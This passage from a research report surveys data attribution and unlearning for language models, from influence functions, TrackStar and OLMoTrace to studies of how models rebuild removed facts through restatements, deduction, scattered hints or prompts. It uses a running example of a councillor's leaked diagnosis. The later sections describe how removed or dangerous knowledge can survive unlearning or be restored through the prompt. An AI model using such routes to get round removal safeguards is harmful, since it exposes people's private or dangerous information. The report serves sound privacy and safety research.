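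The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on q changes as z's weight in training increases, so a negative value means that the document is helpful. Removing z from a corpus of n documents is equivalent to lowering its weight by 1/n, which changes the loss on q by about −I/n. For a toy model with a single weight, a test gradient of −2, a training gradient of −3 and a Hessian of 4, I = −(−2)(1/4)(−3) = −1.5. Removing this document from a corpus of 1,000 therefore raises the loss on q by about 0.0015.

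The derivation assumes that training stopped at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Language models don't meet this condition, so H may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace H with an approximation called the Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping), which guarantees an inverse. The full matrix is also too large to build for a model with 8 billion weights, since it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. A method called LiSSA avoids building it by making repeated small corrections to an initial guess, often thousands of them. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices.

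Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first application of influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They checked their estimates against a local adjustment of the finished model, which stays near its existing weights and outputs, but not against retraining. This gap matters because earlier work, cited by Zhu and Cangelosi, found discrepancies between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks.

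### Estimates from whole training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues took the opposite route in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained many models, each on a random subset of the data, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's output from its subset S:

predicted output(S) = b + Σ wᵢ · 1[example i is in S].

Here b is a constant, and the fitted weight wᵢ serves as the influence of example i. They then tested the formula on subsets that the fit had not used. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models retrained on each new subset. Unlike an influence function, a datamodel is fitted to the results of real retraining, but it requires too many training runs to be used for a large language model.

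Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) needs only the original training run. It works back through every training step to compute how an answer would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the results predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly, and one computation gives a prediction for every possible subset. It takes about as much compute as training the model, and the developer has to repeat it for each answer of interest.

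### Attribution across a pretraining corpus

Researchers compress the gradients to cover a full corpus. *TRAK* (Park and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, a technique called random projection. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) refines this approach for a model with 8 billion parameters and the whole English part of C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages).

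TrackStar computes a gradient for every passage and scales down the entries that are usually large. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximate Hessian correction and rescales all the vectors to the same length. Without this rescaling, long irrelevant passages tend to fill the top ranks. TrackStar estimates a passage's influence on an answer as the dot product of their vectors. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, but the developer computes them once and can reuse them for every later question.

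In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the finished model for ten steps to make an output more likely and another copy for ten steps to make it less likely. They then rank the training passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but both copies still have to process the entire corpus.

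### Matching text instead of measuring influence

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows training documents that share exact text with the answers of the open OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the rarest and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks these documents by BM25, a keyword-matching formula. This takes about 4.5 seconds over 3.2 billion documents because it uses a sorted index and no gradients. The matches are not data attribution, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause of the output.

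If the model wrote "Nora Feld has multiple sclerosis", OLMoTrace could display the forum thread because it contains those words, even if the model would have written that sentence without it. Like any exact search, it would also miss a paraphrase, even one that did affect the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness in program code. Renaming the variables breaks the matching text at each new name, and the true source then no longer ranks first for snippets longer than 15 tokens.

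A third kind of tool looks for documents that support an answer, regardless of their wording or their effect on the model. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested such tools on nine language models that had been trained further on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with paraphrases and decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a supporting document in its top ten for 37.3% of answers, and a ranker trained for the task did so for 52.2%. Many of the questions were deliberately disguised, so these figures are lower than they would be for plain questions. Support is arguably the better criterion for compiling a forget set, since a restatement of Feld's diagnosis belongs in the set even if it had no measurable effect on the model.

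### Five documents that state one fact

The letter and its four restatements show why measured effects can be so small. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 0.6 probability of learning the diagnosis from each of these five documents, independently of the others, leaving aside the three documents that only imply it. The probability that it learns the diagnosis from none of the five is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, so the probability that it learns the diagnosis is about 0.990.

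| Stating documents deleted | Probability that the model knows | Prediction from adding up single-document effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.913 |

Deleting any one document lowers the probability by about 0.015. The five effects add up to 0.077, but deleting all five documents lowers it by 0.990, about 13 times as much. The sum is too low because each leave-one-out effect is measured with the other four documents still in the training data, where the model can learn the fact from them. If each trained model either knows the diagnosis or doesn't, it would take about 600 models trained with the letter and 600 without it to measure an effect of 0.015 at twice its standard error.

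Better estimates of the single-document effects wouldn't help. Dividing the 0.990 equally gives each document 0.198, which adds up correctly for deleting all five but is far too high for deleting one. Any method that adds up fixed per-document scores, including *MAGIC*, has this problem. A datamodel does somewhat better because it learns from subsets that are already missing some of the copies. Fitted on random halves of the corpus, it would give each document a weight of 0.144, for a total of 0.72. It would still predict a 0.47 probability that a model trained without any of the five has learned the diagnosis.

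Group attribution would have to score sets of documents. One way is to add a term for each pair that measures how far the pair's joint effect exceeds the sum of the two documents' separate effects. In the illustration, adding pair terms raises the estimate for all five documents from 0.077 to 0.307, and adding triples raises it to 0.653. The estimate reaches the full 0.990 only with terms for groups of every size up to five. C4's passages form about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ pairs, so even checking pairs requires narrowing down the candidates first.

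*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) shows that ignoring interactions between training examples can lead to a poor choice of examples. Its test used small image classifiers and involved choosing training examples rather than deleting them. A model retrained on the examples with the best individual scores did worse than one retrained on a random selection, because the chosen examples left out whole classes of images.

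Another approach is to delete the top-ranked document, recalculate the scores and repeat. This works in the clinic case, where the effect of the next deletion grows from 0.015 to 0.038, 0.096, 0.24 and finally 0.6, but it isn't reliable in general. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example of a line fitted to five data points, where the point with the largest individual effect isn't in the most influential set of three. A procedure that deletes that point first can never find that set. Yet *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes a series of methods that are even simpler, scoring each example once and taking those with the highest scores.

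Meeus and colleagues measured the effect of redundancy directly. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records, made up of 1,000 unique records and five versions each of 100 others. Four of the five versions had one random token replaced in the answer. They trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of the records. Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.410 on average, while training on the original version of a record with near-duplicates lowered the loss on it by only 0.495. But the models reproduced answers that had near-duplicates far better than unique ones, scoring 0.363 against 0.070 on a measure of word overlap. Judged by their own influence, the records most exposed to extraction would have seemed the safest. Near-duplicates with one changed token are much closer to each other than the newspaper article is to the blog post,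 so the size of the effect may not carry over to paraphrases.

### Influence and explicit statement

Chang and colleagues asked whether the passages that most influence a model's factual answer are the ones that state the fact. They used 5,415 facts in forms such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they measured influence with a method they call a tail-patch, in which they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

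| Passages searched | Selected by | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Labels marking sentences that state the fact | All | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that raise the answer's probability. Even sentences known to state the fact raised that probability less than the passages TrackStar selected. Many of the influential passages only mentioned one of the names or made a type of answer more likely. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Other results were noise, such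 as a podcast listing for a question about Cadillac.

The finding is sound for what Chang and colleagues measured, but they didn't measure the effect of deletion. A tail-patch adds a passage to a model that has finished training. If the model learned a fact early from dozens of pages, one more statement of it changes little, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation affects the most common facts. In the clinic illustration, a sixth restatement would raise the probability by only 0.006, although the first raised it by 0.6. So a low score for a passage that states a fact doesn't show that the model learned the fact elsewhere. Chang and colleagues also found that the two rankings moved closer together as models grew and trained on more text, which suggests that the mismatch could be smaller in today's models.

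### Predictions tested by retraining

The most informative recent test is Yu, Wang and colleagues' *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and varied how many differently worded documents conveyed each fact. TRAK's recall (the share of supporting documents it ranked at the top) fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25 stayed strong throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find by keyword.

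Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the loss function. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual training loss produces a gradient proportional to 1 − p. Once the model is 99% sure of the word "sclerosis" in the newspaper article, that word adds very little to the article's score, even though it is the word that matters. Averaging over all the tokens in a document reduces its contribution further. They therefore switched to a loss based on the odds p/(1 − p), which removes the 1 − p factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

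They also deleted the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing benchmark and retrained the model. At the largest number of deletions they tried, removing the documents chosen by standard TRAK lowered the model's accuracy by 8%, while removing those chosen with the new loss lowered it by 40%. For EK-FAC, the drop went from 30% to 46% with both changes. The two TRAK results differed only because the documents were ranked differently. An auditor who deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model and sees little change therefore can't tell whether the knowledge has other sources or the ranking was poor.

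These experiments used fine-tuning, in which a model sees a small, uniform set of documents. Berdoz and colleagues retrained models from scratch, but the models were small and there were only four test sentences. Removing the passages their method ranked highest raised the loss on those sentences more than removing those ranked highest by BM25 or TrackStar. No one has run a comparable test on a large model's full pretraining corpus.

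*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) is still the best summary of what to expect from influence functions for whole groups of documents. Koh, Ang and colleagues found that the predicted and actual effects of removing a group from the training data correlated surprisingly well across many kinds of group, even where the predictions were far off in size. They also proved that the correlation need not hold in general. A developer might use these predictions to decide which group of documents to examine first, but shouldn't report them as facts about the model.

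### Attribution and the forget set

According to Xue's *OriginBlame* (2026), D'Angelo and colleagues have formalised using attribution to choose a forget set. The developer supplies examples of behaviour that should change and behaviour that should stay the same. An algorithm then uses gradients to look for training examples whose removal would achieve both. In Feld's case, the behaviour to change would be the model naming her illness. Because the algorithm relies on estimated influence, redundancy is likely to be a problem here too.

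OriginBlame is a program that records which author each line or run of tokens came from while a developer prepares a corpus. When an author withdraws consent, it returns the matching lines without consulting the model or measuring their influence on it. In a trial on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting whole datasets would have removed 101 times as much text as necessary, while deleting the lines that OriginBlame returned removed 1.3 times as much. When Xue applied unlearning to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, forget sets chosen this way harmed the model's performance on retained text less than random sets of the same size.

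OriginBlame works well for a novelist who wants her own writing removed. It wouldn't help Feld, who wrote none of the eight documents, because it tracks recorded authorship and doesn't look for people mentioned in the text. Developers also can't apply it to an existing corpus that has already lost its author information.

*GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing forget set and uses attribution to decide how strongly to unlearn each example. The score aᵢ is the dot product of the example's gradient and the average gradient over the retain set. Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(−aᵢ/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are, so the method unlearns examples less strongly when they resemble what the model should keep. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, gradient ascent alone left the model almost unable to reproduce retained answers, with a word-overlap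 score of 0.18, compared with 22.40 when GUARD's weights were used.

The same rule could protect content that should be removed if the forget set is incomplete. Suppose the developer puts Dr Amsel's letter in the forget set with many other leaked letters, but leaves the four restatements in a small retain set. The restatements shift the retain gradient towards Feld's diagnosis, so GUARD unlearns her letter less than the others. Four restatements would make no visible difference in a retain set of millions of documents.

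Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested whether influence estimates could be used to carry out the deletion itself. They slightly altered training images so that further training would move an image classifier's weights in the same direction as deletion should. They compared the result with exact retraining in three paired runs, and it failed their criterion for direct deletion in all three. In the run they examined most closely, the best version still correctly classified every image it was meant to forget, whereas the retrained model got 94.58% right. The study covers random deletions from image classifiers, so it doesn't settle the matter for language models, but it shows that a mathematically reasonable influence estimate can still fail to bring a model close to the retrained one.

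### Before unlearning and afterwards

The methods differ widely in what a developer or auditor needs in order to use them.

| Method | Access to the corpus | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Full text, indexed | The output only |
| OriginBlame | Author records made during data preparation | None |
| TrackStar | Full text | Weights and some statistics from training |
| Method of Berdoz and colleagues | Full text | Weights, and the ability to train two copies briefly |
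| *MAGIC* | Full text | The original training run, repeated for each answer |
| Datamodels | Full text | Many new models trained on random subsets |

Before unlearning, developers can use attribution to find derivative texts that search missed, but it is a poor replacement for search. BM25 needs far less computation and found more of the passages that state a fact. Attribution can still find a passage that shares few words with the query, which someone can then read to see whether it reveals the diagnosis. A small gap between the top two influence scores may also indicate near-duplicates. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, the most influential record for a unique target had 9.1 times the influence of the next one, but only 1.3 times when the target had near-duplicates. When they looked for similarly small gaps among real images in CIFAR-10, they found pairs of near-identical pictures.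 If the letter's influence on the answer barely exceeded that of another document, the developer would have good reason to read that document.

Attribution becomes more helpful once the obvious copies are gone. In the clinic illustration, if a developer deleted four of the documents that state Feld's illness and retrained, the last one would have an effect of 0.6 instead of 0.015. So if a retrained model still names the illness, it makes sense to run attribution on that answer to look for the remaining sources.

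Attribution provides weak evidence after unlearning. A low score for the letter means little, because its content is repeated elsewhere in the corpus and it would have scored low even before unlearning. The formula also assumes that the weights are those produced by training on the corpus. Gradient ascent and NPO change those weights, so an influence score computed on the unlearned model no longer estimates what retraining would do. A high-ranking passage that states the diagnosis shows that the forget set was incomplete, but finding no such passage in the top ranks shows very little. Verifying the influence claim still requires deletion and retraining.

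Redundancy makes the sum of single-document scores too low. The hospital's page and the council minutes would instead make it too high, because they reveal the diagnosis only when combined. If they were the only two sources left, deleting either one would remove the whole effect, so adding their scores would count it twice.

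## How models rebuild facts from indirect sources

A reader who has both the hospital's page and the council minutes can work out Feld's diagnosis in seconds. But a language model processes them at different points in training, perhaps with millions of other documents in between, and may never connect the two. Only experiments can show whether a model would learn the diagnosis from these documents.

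After a developer deletes the original source of a fact, a model can still learn the fact from a restatement, deduce it from other facts it retains, infer it from hints scattered over many documents, or read it in the prompt or through a search tool. It can also guess correctly, and a test that only checks answers may not show whether the model guessed.

### Learning from a restatement

A model can learn Feld's diagnosis from the newspaper article alone, but what it can do with that knowledge depends partly on how the text expresses it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) compares text that states a fact directly with text that refers to it only through an intermediate clue.

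Researchers invented 20 pairs of linked facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for lions. One corpus stated each fact in ten different wordings. The other used temporary labels. For example, a passage might label London red, Paris green and Rome blue, then state that the capital of France is green. A model has to connect the label with the city to find the capital. It can't rely on which names occur together, since all three cities appear beside "France".

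Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on each corpus. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Direct statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question about one fact | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for lions?) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Question that also needs common sense (which of two cities' animals runs faster?) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
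| Two-step question (which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

Models trained on either corpus could answer simple questions, but those trained on the indirect references could use what they learned much more widely. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that direct statements offer. A model can predict "Copperton" after "Andoria" and "capital" because the words occur together, without representing how they are related. To check this, they compared the probability of the correct city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same words with "not" added. Models trained on the direct statements gave the city nearly the same probability in both cases.

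A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better when trained on direct statements, answering only 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly. The gap between training on direct statements and training on indirect references was smaller for real facts that had recently entered Wikipedia. On multi-step questions about those facts, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4% before either kind of training, 61.3% after training on direct statements, and 74.6% after training on indirect references.

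Direct statements are still a problem for Feld because people will ask a simple question about her. The result for indirect references matters more to whoever has to search for derivative texts. For example, a forum post could say that Feld has the same illness as the writer's sister, then mention three paragraphs later that the sister has multiple sclerosis. No sentence in the post names both Feld and multiple sclerosis, yet the post might teach a model her diagnosis more thoroughly than the newspaper article would.

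However, each indirect passage in the experiment contained every step the model needed, whereas the steps here are split between the hospital's page and the council minutes. The study also covers only fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues expect models to learn facts less efficiently when trained from scratch.

### Deducing the fact from what remains

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter goal for unlearning that takes deduction into account. Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, k the fact to remove, U the set of facts that an unlearning method actually removes, and R a set of rules for deriving new facts from old ones. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them when someone applies the rules as often as possible. The method achieves deep unlearning if

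k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

In one example, the fact to be removed is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. If a method removes only the target fact, it can still be deduced from the other two, so the method has to remove either one of those as well.

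There are therefore two minimal sets, meaning sets that block the deduction and contain no unnecessary fact. Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set it came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. If the model knew only these three facts and this one rule, the scores would be:

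| Facts removed | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target and Wyatt's father | No | 1 | 1 |
| Target and Camila's husband | No | 1 | 1 |
| All three | No | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, and two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, while Who's Harry Potter uses the copy to lower the probability of tokens that would reveal the target.

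Gradient ascent easily removed the target fact alone, with little damage to other facts. Deep unlearning was much harder, because blocking every deduction of the target could mean removing more than ten other facts. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept for any model. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when its recall was at least 0.8. The Who's Harry Potter method kept 7% to 21%. Most of the damage was to facts similar to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the other family relationships.

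The definition has two weaknesses. It treats every rule as certain, although Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. It also counts facts without weighing them. In the clinic case, a developer could block the deduction and get the same score by removing either the fact that Feld attends the Thursday clinic or the fact that the clinic treats only people with multiple sclerosis, although patients looking for a clinic need the second fact. The magazine interview wouldn't count, because numb fingers and blurred vision make the diagnosis more likely without proving it.

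Wu and colleagues' scores also don't measure whether a model would make the deduction itself. They are concerned with an adversary who extracts the remaining facts and combines them. The two-step questions in the table from Zhang and colleagues are better evidence. A model that had learned both facts from separate, direct statements combined them 38.8% of the time without writing out any reasoning. Combining the hospital's page with the council minutes is the same kind of problem. A model that first writes down what it knows about Feld and the clinic might do better, although Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study suggesting that written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The models in that study are now several generations old.

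### Questions that depend on a forgotten fact

Researchers have also tested whether an unlearned fact still helps a model answer other questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Breaking Chains*. For example, they had a model unlearn who Tesla's chief executive is, then asked it where Tesla's chief executive was born. When they applied NPO to Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training on the retain set, the share of direct questions whose answers they could still extract fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but the share for multi-step questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%.

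In a multi-step question, the forgotten fact is a hidden step, whereas in deep unlearning it is the conclusion. The model may therefore answer a multi-step question correctly without having rebuilt the fact from other sources, either because the unlearning method only suppressed the direct answer or because the model learned Tesla's connection with the birthplace separately.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a more varied benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They trained each unlearning method only on direct questions, then tested the model on paraphrased, reversed, and two- or three-step questions. For the facts that the model should keep, they chose only ones with no chain of up to three links leading to the target, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a method for removing facts that would help someone deduce the target.

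In the table, a forgetting score of 1 means the model's answers shared no words with the correct ones. The last column measures overlap with the correct answers about retained facts, so higher is better there too. Dahal and colleagues designed NEDS, which combines NPO with training on closely related facts to protect them.

| Model and method | Direct | Paraphrased | Reversed | Multi-step | Retained facts |
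|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

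Reversed questions usually exposed the most. Gradient ascent removed nearly all of Mistral's answers to direct questions but had no useful effect on its answers to reversed ones, where the score fell slightly below its starting point. If the same happened with Feld, the model might stop answering "What illness does Nora Feld have?" but still name her when asked which councillor has multiple sclerosis.

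NEDS scored almost perfectly on multi-step questions, so these questions don't always defeat unlearning, but the score also counts gibberish as forgetting. The original Mistral model already scored 0.582 on multi-step questions, so it had less to forget than the final score suggests. Scores on retained facts often rose after unlearning, so they probably partly reflect how a model phrases its answers.

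In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of reasoning. Their questions require a model to follow a chain of facts, apply a general rule, recognise another name for the same thing, find what several things have in common, eliminate alternatives, or work backwards from something that is false. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop in accuracy from the original model.

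The results varied widely with the kind of reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5% on chains but by only 27.6% on questions that required working backwards. Gradient ascent reduced it by 88.6% on working backwards and 33.3% on elimination. Attention shifting improved the model's ability to apply general rules. On Qwen3-14B, PALU reduced accuracy by 80.4% on direct questions but had almost no effect on working backwards. No kind of question was the hardest for every method, so an auditor can't test just one kind as the worst case.

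Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a model is supposed to forget that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and is then asked on which continent he held citizenship. A model that had never known the country could still guess Europe from his name. Neither benchmark includes a model trained without the facts, so neither can show how many correct answers come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

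### Inferring the fact from scattered hints

Deduction needs only a few clearly stated facts. A model might also combine hundreds of hints that each reveal little. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model draws its conclusion from facts scattered across its training data, not from facts in the prompt. The main study, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024), was motivated by the worry that a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge after a developer had removed every explicit statement of it.

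In the best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones, with about 5,000 records for each code name. They left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, so that the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour, and added noise to the distances. They then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there, although none of the training records contained such questions.

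One of the five cities, labelled City 50337, was Paris. On average, the models named the cities correctly 56% of the time. When choosing between a typical food of the right country and foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57%. No single record identified a city, so the models must have combined many records.

The study had five tasks, and GPT-3.5 did much better on some than on others.

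| Task | Training examples | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a code name refers to | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities distinguished biases of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | What each function computes | Defined most simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones |
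| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced them | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of unknown zeros and ones are odd or even | The unknown values | Gave the correct value 80% probability on average |

For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues controlled for lucky answers by measuring how often a model gave the right answer for one code name when asked about another. A model that answers "Paris" for every code name will sometimes be right about City 50337, but it will score no better than this control.

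Treutlein and colleagues also put the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model (in-context learning). This worked worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity learning. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant ones, and the model wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning. But going from 10 to 200 examples barely helped. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden information during training, because GPT-3.5 seems unable to infer it from remembered examples when answering.

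GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. Even so, the researchers thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may no longer hold.

### What the model learns from the hints

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated some of these experiments on a newer open model, Gemma 3 12B, and examined what had changed inside it. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. These matrices pushed the model's activations in almost the same direction wherever Wang and colleagues looked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

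They then trained a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the activations, instead of the matrices. For Locations and Functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. That was enough for the model to answer questions about the hidden city or function.

This suggests that training on distances finds an adjustment that makes a code name work like "Tokyo", because that one change improves thousands of predictions at once. The model already knows a great deal about Tokyo from pretraining, including where it is and what people eat there, so it can then answer questions about food without further learning. However, separate training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function.

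The effect also depended on which layers Wang and colleagues trained. When they trained LoRA matrices in every layer of Gemma, the model learned almost nothing it could use to answer questions about the hidden cities and functions. It did better when they trained only one well-chosen layer, probably because this kept it from overfitting the training examples.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

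These experiments show that training can produce knowledge that no single document contains. They don't show how often this happens in pretraining, where conditions are much less favourable. In principle, exact distances to three known cities can usually identify a point on the globe, but GPT-3.5 received about 5,000 records for each city it had to identify, nearly all in the same format and with the same code name. Only three documents hint at Feld's diagnosis, including a hospital page that doesn't mention her, and they would be spread among billions of others.

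Pretraining could also be more favourable. Treutlein and colleagues point out that its greater variety might help a model generalise, and a large corpus may contain many more hints about a scientific subject than about one councillor. A direct test would train two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in whether they contain the hints, then ask both models about the hidden fact. None of the studies described here ran this test, so the case that models can rebuild facts from hints scattered through pretraining data rests on analogy.

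### Correct answers without the fact

A model can also give the right answer without any evidence about the person or thing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found a clear example in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without a forget set of 400 question-answer pairs, then had GPT-4o judge whether the responses revealed the removed information. Direct questions name the author, while indirect ones describe the author only in general terms.

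| Model | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Trained without the forget set | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| Trained on everything, then NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| Trained on everything, then RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

The model trained without the forget set still leaked on 23.75% of the direct questions. One of these questions asks how the author Elvin Mammadov's home city, Baku, inspired him. The removed answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the model's answer mentions its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Kim and colleagues attribute such answers to regularities in the benchmark, where invented authors tend to be inspired by their home towns in similar ways. The judge was supposed to ignore anything one could guess from the question, but this answer looks easy to guess,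 so the 23.75% figure may overstate the real leakage.

Such a guess differs from an inference about a particular person. The answer about Baku would have been much the same for any author from that city. A model that inferred Feld's illness from the clinic she attends would change its answer if the minutes named a different clinic. To help separate the two, an auditor could use the control that Treutlein and colleagues used and ask the same question about a hundred other councillors. If the model named multiple sclerosis just as often for them, its answer about Feld would not be evidence that it knew anything about her.

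On direct questions, NPO and RMU leaked less than the retraining standard, a model trained without the forget set. On indirect questions, RMU leaked about four times as much as the retrained model and nearly as much as it had before unlearning. A test with only direct questions would have made RMU look like the best method in the table.

### Reading the fact in the prompt

The last route works even if training leaves no trace of the fact. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user can restore removed knowledge by putting it in the prompt. In its example, a model that must not reason about tigers has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras.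 A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat under any name, and the model can reason about it as before.

The argument applies even to exact unlearning. The most complete way to remove a concept is to train a model that never encounters it, but even that model can learn the concept from a prompt. Removing the building blocks too would prevent this, but would also reduce what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent harmful uses also need to filter prompts and answers. They accept that filters have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

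If the user has to supply the missing knowledge, as with the pasted council minutes, unlearning has arguably done its job. That argument is less convincing when the user supplies only a small, harmless piece and the model does the difficult part. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments, so their argument doesn't establish how often this happens. Later tests have measured how well models trained on filtered corpora use the missing information when it appears in the prompt.

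If the newspaper article is still online, a model with a search tool may find it and report Feld's diagnosis even without a knowledgeable user, whether or not any of the eight documents was in its training corpus. The content-removed reference would then reveal as much as the original model. Changing the weights cannot prevent this, so Feld would have to ask the newspaper to take down the article, or ask for restrictions on what the search tool returns.

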